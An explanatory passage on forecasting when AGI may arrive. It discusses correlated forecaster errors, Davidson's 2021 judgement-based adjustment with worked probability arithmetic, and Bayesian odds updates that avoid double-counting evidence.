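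The forecasting methods are less independent than they may seem. The review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. An impressive new model can also influence survey respondents, prediction market bettors and the people who choose a compute model's settings, all within a few weeks. Agreement among the methods is evidence that AI is progressing quickly, but much of it may reflect the same evidence counted more than once.

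Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. They also name developments that should make people reconsider long timelines, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. The 26% that Anthropic reported for August isn't directly comparable with that threshold, because it counts work that a person supervised.

### Adjusting a forecast by judgement

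Forecasters rarely take a model's output as their final answer. They usually ask what the model leaves out, decide whether those omissions suggest an earlier or a later date, and adjust the result by an amount that seems reasonable. Eli Lifland, for example, added more than a year to his model's date to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

Davidson documented an adjustment of this kind in 2021. His framework gave some probability to AGI in the next few years, although the AI systems of the time were plainly far from it. He suggested that people who could rule out AGI before 2025 should treat those years as further failures. In the calendar version, that means 69 failures and 11 remaining attempts:

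11 ÷ (300 + 69 + 10) ≈ 2.9%

In his full forecast, the same step lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Part of the drop comes from having fewer years left, and the rest comes from the added failures.

The judgement behind the adjustment was correct, since AGI did not arrive by 2025. But the adjusted forecast is limited because that is the only fact it uses about those years. It leaves out other evidence, such as AI learning to write software and solve hard mathematical problems.

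A forecaster can include that evidence by adjusting the odds. A probability of 4.6% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 21. Suppose progress as fast as that of the past few years is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will arrive later or never. The odds then become 10 to 21, or about 32%. The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real one. A factor of three would give about 13%, and a factor of 30 would give about 59%.

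The adjustment should use only evidence that the model doesn't already include. Davidson's calendar count includes nothing about what AI can do, so a forecaster can safely update it on time horizons or test scores. The AI Futures Model already includes time horizons, so moving its date earlier because they are growing quickly counts the same trend twice.
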